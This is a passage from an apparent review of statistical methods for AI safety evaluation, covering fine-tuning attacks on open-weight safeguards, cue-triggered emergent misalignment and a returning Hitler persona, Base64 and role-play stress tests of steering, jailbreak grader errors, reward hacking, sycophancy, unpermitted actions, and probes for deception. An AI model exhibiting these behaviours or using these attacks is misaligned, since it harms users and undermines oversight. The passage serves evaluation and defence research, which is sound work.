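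A different defence is to keep hazardous text out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. But in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied a fine-tuning attack to two of the released models. They found that the advantage of filtering could vanish or even reverse if they first rewrote a model's weights in an equivalent form, without changing its answers.

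*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it examined could stop a model from relearning the material once the researchers had tuned the attack enough. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a newer defence held WMDP-Bio accuracy to 36 per cent after a retraining attack, compared with 63 per cent for its baseline. That is a large improvement against the attack tested, but it doesn't show how the defence would fare against others.

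Comparisons are also hard to interpret if methods leave models with different amounts of knowledge before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing versions with nearly identical accuracy before the attack, and its method still left less for the attacker to recover.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most of the leading models with public weights. It also treats choosing the modifications for a worst-case estimate as an unsolved problem.

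### Failures that appear only with a cue

The worst condition can matter even when nobody is attacking the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined remedies for emergent misalignment, the failure that can follow training on narrow bad material such as insecure code. The remedies worked on the standard test questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

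| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test (%) | With a cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the training data | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Diluting insecure code to 20% of the training data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.4 |
| Presenting the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

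A random sample of conversations could easily miss such a failure. If one conversation in 100 contained the cue, a misalignment rate of 22.3 per cent in those conversations would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. But the cue would be part of a coding assistant's ordinary work.

Averaging over questions hid further differences. GPT-4o's average rate with the cue rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

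Dubiński and colleagues also found a remedy that improved a model's ordinary behaviour but led to very bad behaviour in a special case. The remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't adopt it more generally. They tried it on data that leads GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a user requests a particular answer format.

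Models trained on these data without inoculation gave Hitler as their name in 31 per cent of answers. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so in at most 1 per cent of answers. But when the researchers repeated the training instruction during the test, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. Some harmless instructions with similar wording also brought the persona back, though the rates varied greatly between training seeds.

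The analysis with cues excluded one of the ten models because inoculation had failed to suppress the persona in that model even without a cue. This is reasonable in a study of hidden failures, but a worst-case assessment of inoculation would have to include that model.

### Stress tests of steering

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a worst-case rule into *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal signals. They choose the steering strength once and keep it fixed, since a developer couldn't adjust it for every user. A method must control the intended behaviour, preserve general abilities and remain effective under stress. For the last requirement, they calculate

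retention = probability of the desired answer under stress / probability in ordinary use

and judge each method by its lowest retention in any stress test. They report eight combinations of model and method for a task in which the desired behaviour is refusal. Only one passed the stress requirement, and it failed the requirement for control in ordinary use.

The mean would have given a very different impression of one method, ITI. Its mean retention on Llama-2-13B was 0.976, the highest of the eight methods, but its worst was 0.653. The probability of the desired answer was 0.75 in ordinary use and 0.88 under a role-playing prompt, but only 0.49 when the researchers encoded the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The improvement under role-play offset much of that loss in the mean.

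Like any ratio, a worst-case ratio can be higher because its baseline is lower. The combination that passed was the method CAA on Gemma-7B, where the probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a retention of 0.83. With CAA on Llama-2-13B, the probability fell from 0.75 to 0.48, a retention of 0.64, and the combination failed. Both did equally poorly in the worst stress test, and the Gemma combination passed because it had worked less well to begin with. Reporting the worst probability alongside the retention would have made this obvious.

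### The worst tested case is only a lower bound

However many conditions researchers test, an untested one may be worse. Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible inputs of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. Even a perfectly measured worst-case result is therefore a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

Statistical extrapolation can help when the untested cases come from the same source as the tested ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n future queries will have a risk above some threshold. If a share q of all queries exceeds the threshold, then

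probability of at least one such query = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1 in 10,000 queries is dangerous, a test of 100 queries has a 1 per cent chance of including one, while 100,000 queries after release will almost certainly include several.

Researchers usually don't know q, so they estimate it from the most extreme results in a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. A method based on the extreme results had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Such forecasts are least reliable against adversaries, who can choose kinds of query that the test didn't include.

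### Noise inflates the worst observed result

The rate measured in the worst condition also tends to be higher than that condition's true rate, because conditions with bad luck are more likely to come out worst. Suppose a method misbehaves at the same true rate p in all N conditions and researchers run n trials in each. Then

expected worst observed rate ≈ p + e × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where e is the average of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

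With p = 10 per cent and 50 trials per condition, the standard error is 4.2 points. For 20 conditions, e is 1.87, so the worst observed rate averages about 18 per cent even though no condition is worse than any other. With five conditions it would average 15 per cent, so testing more conditions makes the same method look worse. With 20 conditions and 500 trials in each, the worst observed rate would average 12.5 per cent.

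The inflation is greatest when many conditions have similar true rates. If one condition is far worse than the rest, as with method A's 38 per cent, noise will rarely change which condition measures worst, so that condition's measured rate is nearly unbiased.

The same calculation casts doubt on small effects of the "best" attack. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The highest of five independent scores would average 26.6 per cent, even if none of the attacks had any effect. The rise from 0.26 to 0.28 for representation rerouting could therefore be mostly noise, but the rise to 0.66 could not be.

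Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this problem in measures of how unequally a model performs for different social groups. The measured gap between the best and worst group is too large on average, especially when some groups are small. Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't solve the problem, because resampling adds more noise. In one income data set, the usual measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but these disappeared after Lum and colleagues corrected for noise.

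The most direct remedy is to retest the worst condition on fresh data and report the new rate. Bad luck in the first test doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate is unbiased for that condition. A different condition may actually be the worst, so retesting the worst three or four is safer. The report should also give the number of conditions and the number of trials in each, so readers can judge how much of the result could be luck. In the example where 20 conditions all have a true failure rate of 10 per cent, the worst would show at least 13 failures in 50 trials (26 per cent) in only about 2 per cent of studies. A result that high would be good evidence that the conditions really differ.

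Averaging the worst fraction reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. In the same example, the mean of the worst four conditions would be about 16 per cent. A hierarchical model can also correct extreme results by moving them towards the average.

More trials don't correct a grader's mistakes, and searching for the worst answer makes those mistakes more important. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if a grader wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ. With f = 1 per cent and K = 100, this is 63 per cent, so an attack that never works would seem to succeed on most requests.

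*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders with human labels and found that attacks based on repeated sampling benefited particularly from the graders' errors. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. With a reported success rate of 80 per cent and a precision of 50 per cent, the corrected rate is 40 per cent. Precision can differ between attacks, so researchers need to check a sample of flagged answers from the attack that came out worst.

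## What does a hierarchical model add to an average?

A hierarchical model uses the same data as an average or a worst-case result, but it estimates the average effect, the effect in each condition, and how much the true effects vary between conditions. Researchers can use these estimates to calculate how likely a method is to do harm in an untested condition.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose researchers have measured an effect in each of k conditions. Let yᵢ be the observed effect in condition i and sᵢ its standard error, which reflects the limited number of test items and seeds. With "~" meaning "is a random draw from", the model is

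yᵢ ~ Normal(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

In the first line, noise makes the observed effect differ from the true effect θᵢ. In the second, the true effects vary between conditions, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. More test items would reduce sᵢ but not τ.

Observed effects vary for both reasons, so their variance is roughly τ² + s² if every condition has the same standard error s. Subtracting s² from the observed variance gives a simple estimate of τ². If the observed effects have a variance of 80 and each has a standard error of 4 percentage points, then τ² is about 80 − 16 = 64, and τ is about 8 points. Statistical software uses more refined versions of this calculation.

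The estimate of μ is a weighted average of the observed effects, with weights

wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

and its standard error is 1/√(w₁ + … + wₖ). As *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains, a larger τ makes the weights more similar. If τ is zero, a condition with a standard error of 1 counts 16 times as much as one with a standard error of 4. If τ is 8, it counts only 1.2 times as much, because even a perfect measurement in one condition reveals little about the others.

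The estimate for a single condition combines its own result with the average:

estimate of θᵢ = B × yᵢ + (1 − B) × μ, where B = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves each result towards the mean. It is a compromise between two simpler approaches, which *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) calls complete pooling and no pooling. Complete pooling assumes that the effect is the same everywhere (τ = 0, so B = 0). No pooling analyses each condition separately (τ is very large, so B is close to 1). Partial pooling uses the data to determine where the estimates should fall between these extremes.

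Suppose a method reduces misbehaviour by 6 points on average (μ = −6) and τ is 8 points. In one condition, misbehaviour appears to rise by 10 points. If the standard error there is 4, B is 0.8 and the estimate becomes +6.8. If the standard error is 8, B is 0.5 and the estimate becomes +2. A hierarchical model pulls noisier results further toward the average, which reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking out the worst of many noisy results.

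### The average effect and the effect in a new condition

Now suppose that the estimate of −6 comes from 36 conditions, each with a standard error of 4 points, and that τ is again 8. The standard error of the mean is √(80/36), or about 1.5. The same data then produce three very different intervals:

| Quantity | 95% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Common effect, if all conditions had the same true effect | −7.3 to −4.7 |
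| Average effect, allowing conditions to differ | −9 to −3 |
| True effect in one new condition | −22 to +10 |

The third is a prediction interval. Its width reflects both the uncertainty about the mean and the spread of true effects:

prediction interval = μ ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²) = −6 ± 1.96 × √(1.5² + 8²)

The square root is 8.14, and zero lies 6/8.14, or 0.74, standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 23 per cent of its area beyond that point, so the method has a 23 per cent chance of increasing misbehaviour in a new condition.

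Most readers of a safety study want to know how well a method will work with their own model and task, and the prediction interval gives a likely range for that effect. The interval for the mean shows only that the method helps on average. That may be enough for a regulator who will apply the method in hundreds of similar settings, but a company with a single chatbot will get one draw from the distribution of effects. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) notes that statisticians increasingly recommend prediction intervals for combining medical and other studies, a field that long focused on the average and its interval.

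Testing more conditions would barely narrow this prediction interval. With infinitely many conditions, the standard error of the mean would be zero, but the interval would still run from about −22 to +10. A company can learn much more by testing the method in its own setting or by finding out why the effects differ.

### Practical equivalence

*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) applies this kind of model to pairs of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. The conditions are datasets, and the effect is the difference in accuracy. The model gives each dataset its own noise level and allows for the correlation between repeated tests that share training data. It assumes that the true differences follow Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but can allow more extreme values.

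The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each unknown quantity, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. Corani and colleagues use the posterior to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter. They treat two classifiers as equally good if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, a range called the region of practical equivalence. The limits of this region are a judgement, and an analyst can choose others.

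A hierarchical model can overturn the conclusion drawn from a win count. Corani and colleagues compared a decision-tree program, J48, with a slightly modified version on 54 datasets. The modified version won on most of them, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave a p-value that rounds to 0.00. But most of the differences were below one point, and the researchers concluded from the hierarchical model that the programs were practically equivalent, even when they halved the range of differences that counted as equivalent.

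In simulations with 50 datasets and a true average difference of half a point, the signed-rank test found a significant difference about 25 per cent of the time. The hierarchical model never did, and it found equivalence about 40 per cent of the time. However, it more often misses differences just outside the region of equivalence.

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) recommends hierarchical models in place of significance tests, and its results show how easily readers can misinterpret the probabilities these models produce. It compares two classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on the same 54 datasets. The analysis gave 0.72 for AODE being better by more than a point, 0.28 for equivalence and 0 for naive Bayes being better. The program draws many possible values of the mean and spread from the posterior, and each probability is the share of draws in which that outcome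 is the most likely one. It is not the chance of that outcome on the next dataset. Although its probability was 0, naive Bayes was ahead by more than a point in the actual measurements on three datasets, while AODE was ahead by that much on 24 and the two were within a point of each other on the other 27.

This difference is serious for a safety decision, because a safety team needs to report the chance that a method increases misbehaviour. In the worked example with a mean of −6, suppose that changes of less than 2 points don't matter. A new condition then has a 69 per cent chance of a useful reduction in misbehaviour, a 15 per cent chance of no important change and a 16 per cent chance of a harmful increase. The counting procedure would give the reduction a probability of almost 100 per cent, because a reduction is the most likely outcome in nearly every draw.

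An average difference near zero doesn't establish equivalence either. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) used the same approach to compare a simple baseline with 19 methods that combine several kinds of data, such as X-rays and laboratory results, on nine datasets. The baseline and the best model using a single kind of data differed by only 0.2 points on average, but the estimated probability that they were equivalent was 0.06. Each did clearly better on some datasets.

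### Does pooling make the estimates more accurate?

Without pooling, the average squared error of the estimate for one condition is s². Shrinkage with the correct mean and spread lowers it to B × s², a reduction of 20 per cent when τ is 8 and s is 4, and of 50 per cent when both are 8. Corani and colleagues prove that shrinkage also reduces this error when the tests are correlated, and that the true effects don't have to be normally distributed.

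They checked this by simulating two groups of datasets, with true differences of about 0.5 and 2 points. Pooling cut the average squared error from 0.00036 to 0.00017 with five datasets and to 0.00012 with 50. The separate estimates did not improve as the number of datasets grew, because each used data from only one dataset.

Shrinkage can hide a real pattern even when it reduces the average error. The noise in this simulation had a standard deviation of 1.9 points and the true spread was only about 0.75, so B was about 0.14. If the model estimated the spread correctly, it would shrink the 1.5-point gap between the groups to about 0.2. Shrinkage also makes the estimate worse for a truly exceptional condition. If the true effect in one condition is +10, the mean is −6, and both τ and s are 8, the estimate will be +2 on average. Pooling therefore doesn't replace retesting a condition that looks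 unusually bad.

A hierarchical model helps most when there is little data for each condition. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling* (2026) simulated trials at 100 sites. Its best hierarchical models reduced the typical error by 18 per cent compared with separate estimates when each site had 100 participants, but by only 6 per cent when each had 1,000. Two of the alternatives it tested were less accurate than separate estimates throughout, so combining data from many sites doesn't guarantee an improvement.

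### Pass/fail results

Most safety tests record whether a model misbehaved, so the data are ones and zeros. Analysts usually model the log odds, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. For a comparison of an intervention with no intervention, a suitable model is

logit(p) = a + model + task + seed + (b + model effect + task effect) × treated

where "treated" is 1 with the intervention and 0 without. The terms outside the brackets describe how often misbehaviour occurs without the intervention, which differs between models, tasks and training seeds. Inside the brackets, b is the average effect, and the other two terms let the effect differ between models and tasks. Each group of terms has its own spread, which the analyst estimates from the data. The spreads inside the brackets take the place of τ.

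*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) analyses 72 separately trained language models, three for each combination of training conditions. It gives each one its own seed term because answers from the same language model aren't independent. Hardy and colleagues used a larger hierarchical model in their study of AI agents, where partial pooling allowed them to include combinations with few results.

Task terms often account for much of the variation in results. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy in models that process images, differences between test items accounted for 45 per cent of the variance on the log-odds scale. The item effects had a standard deviation of 1.66, so an item one standard deviation above average had about five times the odds of a sycophantic response as an average item.

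Researchers should convert effects from log odds back into percentages before making a decision. A change of −0.5 in log odds lowers a misbehaviour rate of 50 per cent to 38 per cent, but it lowers a rate of 2 per cent only to 1.2 per cent.

A logistic model has no finite best estimate of the log odds for a group whose results are all failures or all successes. Safe AI models produce such groups. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested 30 models and had to drop the three with no harmful outcomes from its regression, so its odds ratios describe only the models that sometimes failed. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of automated code editing, all runs agreed in 82 per cent of the cells, and the researchers switched to a linear model of the success probability.

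A Bayesian model can keep such groups, because its priors rule out infinite values. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) used a Bayesian analysis for this reason. But the prior then supplies information that the data lack. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that its data can't identify the effect for ten models whose teams never succeeded.

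### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has developed free software for fitting hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the software and works through three evaluations. In the most fully nested version, a language model's ability in a subdomain varies randomly around its ability in a wider domain, which varies randomly around its overall ability. The overall abilities of different language models vary randomly around a common mean.

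One evaluation concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. For domain j, the model is

number correct ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(mean over domains, σ²)

The estimates were 47 per cent for coding (95 per cent interval 44 to 49) and 84 per cent for reasoning (83 to 85). Merging all the questions would give an overall score of about 78 per cent, because there are five times as many reasoning questions as coding questions. The hierarchical model's overall score is midway between the two domains, at roughly two thirds.

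This corrects the imbalance, but so does a simple average of the two percentages. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare bars of one standard error with their own 95 per cent intervals, which are about twice as wide by definition. Conventional 95 per cent intervals would be 44 to 50 and 83 to 85, almost the same as theirs. With thousands of questions per domain, pooling hardly changes the domain estimates.

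Two domains also provide very little information about the spread between domains, so the prior matters. Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior with a 95 per cent probability that σ is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but each domain is about 0.9 from the midpoint. Their samples were large enough to outweigh this prior. With 20 questions per domain and a σ of 0.1, the shrinkage formula would move the coding estimate about 95 per cent of the way to the mean and nearly erase the difference between the domains. That is a concern because Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

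Another evaluation, closer to a comparison of interventions, tests whether more reasoning effort improves agents' performance on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks, with about ten attempts per task. The hierarchical model estimates a separate effect for each language model at each of three difficulty levels. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. An overall average would not have shown where the extra effort was worthwhile.

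On most tasks, the agents either always succeeded or always failed. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which draws a success probability for each group of attempts from a distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. By a standard measure, it predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model.

Their rule for equivalence is less convincing. They treat two language models as equivalent if one's 95 per cent interval lies inside the other's. Under this rule, a model whose interval is 30 to 70 per cent because it has few data counts as equivalent to one whose interval is 58 to 62 per cent. Corani and colleagues' region of practical equivalence avoids this problem, since a wide posterior can't fit inside a narrow region.

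### Hierarchical models in recent safety studies

Safety researchers have begun to use these models, but mainly to correct for repeated measurements. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with delusions, includes terms for the simulated user and the conversation, because successive turns in a conversation aren't independent. These terms make the error bars more realistic, but they don't show how much an effect would vary between chatbots.

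*Propensity Inference* (2026) used HiBayES to estimate how 12 features of a situation affect the odds that a model takes an action without permission. The analysis gives each pairing of model and environment its own baseline rate, but assumes that a feature has the same effect in every pairing analysed together. It therefore estimates average effects, but not how much they vary between conditions, which a prediction interval for a new environment would need to include.

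The biology trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) let the effect vary by task. It used five laboratory tasks to compare participants who had access to language models with others who had only the internet. The researchers fitted one model with independent effects for each task and another with partial pooling, and chose the partially pooled model because it predicted left-out data better. This is a good way to choose between the two, although five tasks are too few to estimate precisely how much the effect varies between them.

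Allowing effects to vary can change the main result. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tested whether the same content succeeds more often through one input channel than another, and whether this gap differs between two categories of model. The estimated difference between the categories fell from 1.71 to 1.45 in log odds when the analysis allowed each of the ten models its own channel effect, but the 95 per cent interval stayed at plus or minus 0.13. With only ten models, an interval that narrow would require the channel effect to vary by no more than about 0.1 within each category. Such close agreement is possible but unusual enough to justify checking the fit.

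A simpler approach is to use an ordinary logistic regression with standard errors that allow for repeated use of the same cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used this to compare four ways of deploying language models, replacing the hierarchical model it had registered. It tested separately whether the effects differed between models or benchmarks. This approach is reasonable for describing the models and benchmarks tested, but it doesn't provide a distribution from which to predict the effect on a new model or benchmark.

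### When the assumptions fail

A hierarchical model assumes that the conditions are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, researchers have no reason to expect a larger effect in one condition than in another. Its predictions apply to a new condition only if that condition comes from the same population. If all 36 conditions in the worked example involve small models answering questions in English, the 23 per cent chance of harm doesn't apply to a large model operating a computer in Japanese.

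**A hierarchical model needs enough conditions to estimate the spread.** If researchers measured the effects exactly and found a standard deviation of 8 points among six conditions, a 95 per cent interval for τ would run from 5 to 20. With 36 conditions, it would run from 6.5 to 10.4. The formula with 1.96 does not account for this uncertainty, so a common correction replaces 1.96 with a larger value from Student's t distribution, 2.57 for six conditions. For six conditions with a mean of −6, a τ of 8 and a standard error of 4 in each condition, the corrected prediction interval is about −29 to +17.

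**Normal tails.** In the six-condition table comparing methods A and B, A's rate minus B's has a mean of 3.5 points and a standard deviation of 11, mostly because of the sixth condition. A normal model would treat a 20-point advantage for A as quite plausible, even though A never won by more than one point. It would also put A's chance of doing better in a new condition at just under 40 per cent, even though A won in five of the six.

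Student's t distribution can accommodate such an outlier, but six results provide little information about how heavy the tails should be. Even with 54 datasets, the choice of prior for the tails affected one of Corani and colleagues' conclusions. The probability that the hidden naive Bayes classifier was better than J48 was 0.87 with their preferred prior and 0.95 with another reasonable one.

Models from one family often respond alike, so their effects aren't independent. Suppose researchers test eight models, four from each of two families, and measure each effect exactly. If the standard deviation of effects across models (τ) is 8 points and the models are independent, the standard error of the mean is 2.8 points. If half of the variance lies between families, the standard error is 4.5 points. A family term in the hierarchical model accounts for this similarity, but two families are too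 few to estimate the spread between families well.

When there are few conditions, the prior for τ can determine how much the model pools. Researchers can repeat the analysis with narrower and wider priors, or compare it with a method that needs no priors, as *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) did in a study of errors shared by language models. If the chance of harm changes from 5 to 30 per cent between analyses, researchers should report both figures.

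Prediction intervals can also be too narrow. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) tested four models for predicting a replication's result from earlier studies. For all four, one type of 95 per cent interval contained the result less than 95 per cent of the time, whether the true effects varied a little or a lot.

### Opposite effects in one population

A single normal distribution is especially misleading when a method reduces one type of failure and increases another, as consistency training did with reward hacking and sycophancy. Suppose a method changes reward hacking by −14 points on average and sycophancy by +2, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each failure type. If 18 of the 36 conditions test each type, the overall mean is −6 and the spread is about 8, as in the worked example.

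The method almost never does harm in reward-hacking conditions and usually does harm in sycophancy conditions, but the single-population model would again give a 23 per cent chance of harm in a new condition of either type. The average effect of −6 is not typical of either. Shrinkage can also make a harmful effect look like a benefit. If a sycophancy condition has an observed effect of +2 and a standard error of 8, the estimate becomes about −2.

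The remedy is to add a condition-level predictor, a known feature of each condition that may explain why effects differ:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ + βxᵢ, τ²)

Here xᵢ is 0 for reward hacking and 1 for sycophancy, so μ is the average effect on reward hacking and β is the difference between the two averages. The spread τ now covers only the variation within each failure type. With 18 conditions of each type and a standard error of 4 per condition, the results would be:

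| New condition | 95% prediction interval | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Type unknown, single-population model | −22 to +10 | 23% |
| Reward hacking | −18 to −10 | close to 0 |
| Sycophancy | −2 to +6 | 81% |

Real predictors rarely explain this much. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that, in a large collection of development studies, the best single predictor reduced τ² by about 10 per cent in the median case. That would lower τ from 8 to only 7.6. In the replication study, a model with predictors gave the most accurate forecasts, but the predictors helped less as the unexplained variation grew.

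Researchers also need to choose predictors before seeing the results, because with many candidates and few conditions, one of them will by chance seem to explain the differences. A predictor for failure type can't forecast the effect on a type that nobody has tested. To make that forecast, the model has to treat failure types as draws from a population, and a study with only two or four types provides very little information about how much they vary.

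## What if different methods win in different conditions?

The best method can differ between conditions. A team doesn't have to use one method everywhere, so a method that does worse on average may still be worth having if it does much better in a few conditions. Its value depends on what it adds to the methods the team already has.

In the table comparing methods A and B, A does better in five of the six conditions and B does better in the sixth. A team that can tell which condition it faces would use the better method in each, for an average misbehaviour rate of 6.7 per cent. Using only B gives 7.5 per cent, and using only A gives 11.0. Having A as well as B available therefore lowers the average by 0.8 points, while having B as well as A lowers it by 4.3, so B contributes more even though it does better in only one condition. A team that can't tell the conditions apart has to choose one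 method for all of them and gains nothing from having the other.

### The sparse-probing study

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) measured what a new method adds to a toolkit of existing ones. It studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal signals to detect things such as deception. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites those signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features seem to match recognisable concepts, so the researchers thought that probes built on them, or sparse probes, might work better when data is scarce or messy.

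They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising spam or front-page headlines, and trained classifiers, called probes, on the signals of the model Gemma-2-9B. The existing toolkit had five methods that read the raw signals: logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of them, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

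Their "quiver of arrows" test treats each method as an arrow and works as follows for each dataset:

1. Train all the existing methods and choose the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples kept out of training.
2. Record the chosen method's AUC on separate test data.
3. Repeat both steps with the sparse probes among the candidates.
4. Subtract the first test result from the second.

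In symbols, if P is the existing toolkit and P′ is the toolkit with the new method added,

gain = test AUC of the method chosen from P′ − test AUC of the method chosen from P

The test data play no part in the choice, so the gain reflects what a practitioner could achieve without knowing the answer in advance.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than when sparse probes weren't an option. The procedure chose the same method either way on the other 99 datasets, so the drop must have come from the 14 where a sparse probe won on validation data. On those 14, the methods that the sparse probes replaced would have done better on average.

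Sparse probes might still have been useful in harder conditions, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried four:

- **Scarce data:** 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples.
- **Imbalance:** 19 mixtures, with positive examples making up between 5 and 95 per cent of the data.
- **Label noise:** 11 levels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted inputs:** eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

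The quiver test found no meaningful average gain at any level of scarcity or imbalance. It isn't suitable for the other two conditions, because validation data with wrong labels or unshifted inputs are a poor guide to the test data. For those conditions, the researchers compared one sparse probe with logistic regression, which again did better on average. A sparse probe can fail on shifted inputs. For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUC of 0.99), but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

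### How noise produces wins without gains

Validation scores are noisy, so a method can come first by luck. Suppose an existing method has a true AUC of 0.90 on every dataset, a new one has 0.89, and noise gives the measured gap a standard deviation of 0.02. The new method will score higher on 31 per cent of datasets. A team that picks the higher-scoring method on each dataset will lose 0.01 AUC on those datasets, which lowers its average across all datasets by 0.003.

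Entering several versions of the new method increases the number of false wins, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With six versions and independent errors, one would look best on about 68 per cent of datasets, and the average loss would be 0.007. Real versions share validation data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. Kantamneni and colleagues entered sparse probes with three autoencoder sizes and two feature counts, and acknowledge that this could count against sparse probes in the quiver test. But the baselines were also ahead in a direct comparison of test scores, so noisy selection doesn't explain the whole result.

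Other wins came only from tie-breaking. With very few training examples, most methods had a perfect validation score, and the procedure broke ties in favour of sparse probes. How often it chose a sparse probe is therefore weak evidence of how well sparse probes work in that condition.

The average gain is also limited because it weights all 113 tasks equally. If one of the 14 selected datasets concerned sabotage, a real improvement there could matter more than small losses on the other 13. In that case, a team should retest the new method on fresh data for the sabotage task.

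### Later results on sparse probes

The main probes in this study read only the last token of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the sparse probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the baselines could also use the whole text. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the study reports a sample of 60. The changes therefore come from a handful of datasets.

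*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion. It used activations from a version of ChatGPT to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Sparse probes that covered the whole text generally beat ordinary probes on the last token, though not for sentiment when training data were scarce. These sparse probes generalised worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests with shifted inputs.

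Tillman and Mossing also tried prompted probing, which asks the model whether a text contains, for example, harassment, and then probes the signals the question produces. It worked about as well as sparse probing when there was plenty of data, and better when there was little. Combining the two methods was not substantially better than using either alone on harassment, the one task they used to illustrate this.

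Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a negative result for sparse autoencoders in detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data, whose true features are known. Ordinary probes scored 0.97 on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and the best sparse autoencoder scored about 0.88. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the noise and labelling errors of real language data.

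*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how easily a large set of features can produce impressive results. Even in autoencoders with important parts frozen at random values, the best single feature classified texts about as well as one from a fully trained autoencoder. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. That is plausible, but it means a team can't infer from the positive results alone that sparse probes would improve its own toolkit.

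### Steering against prompting

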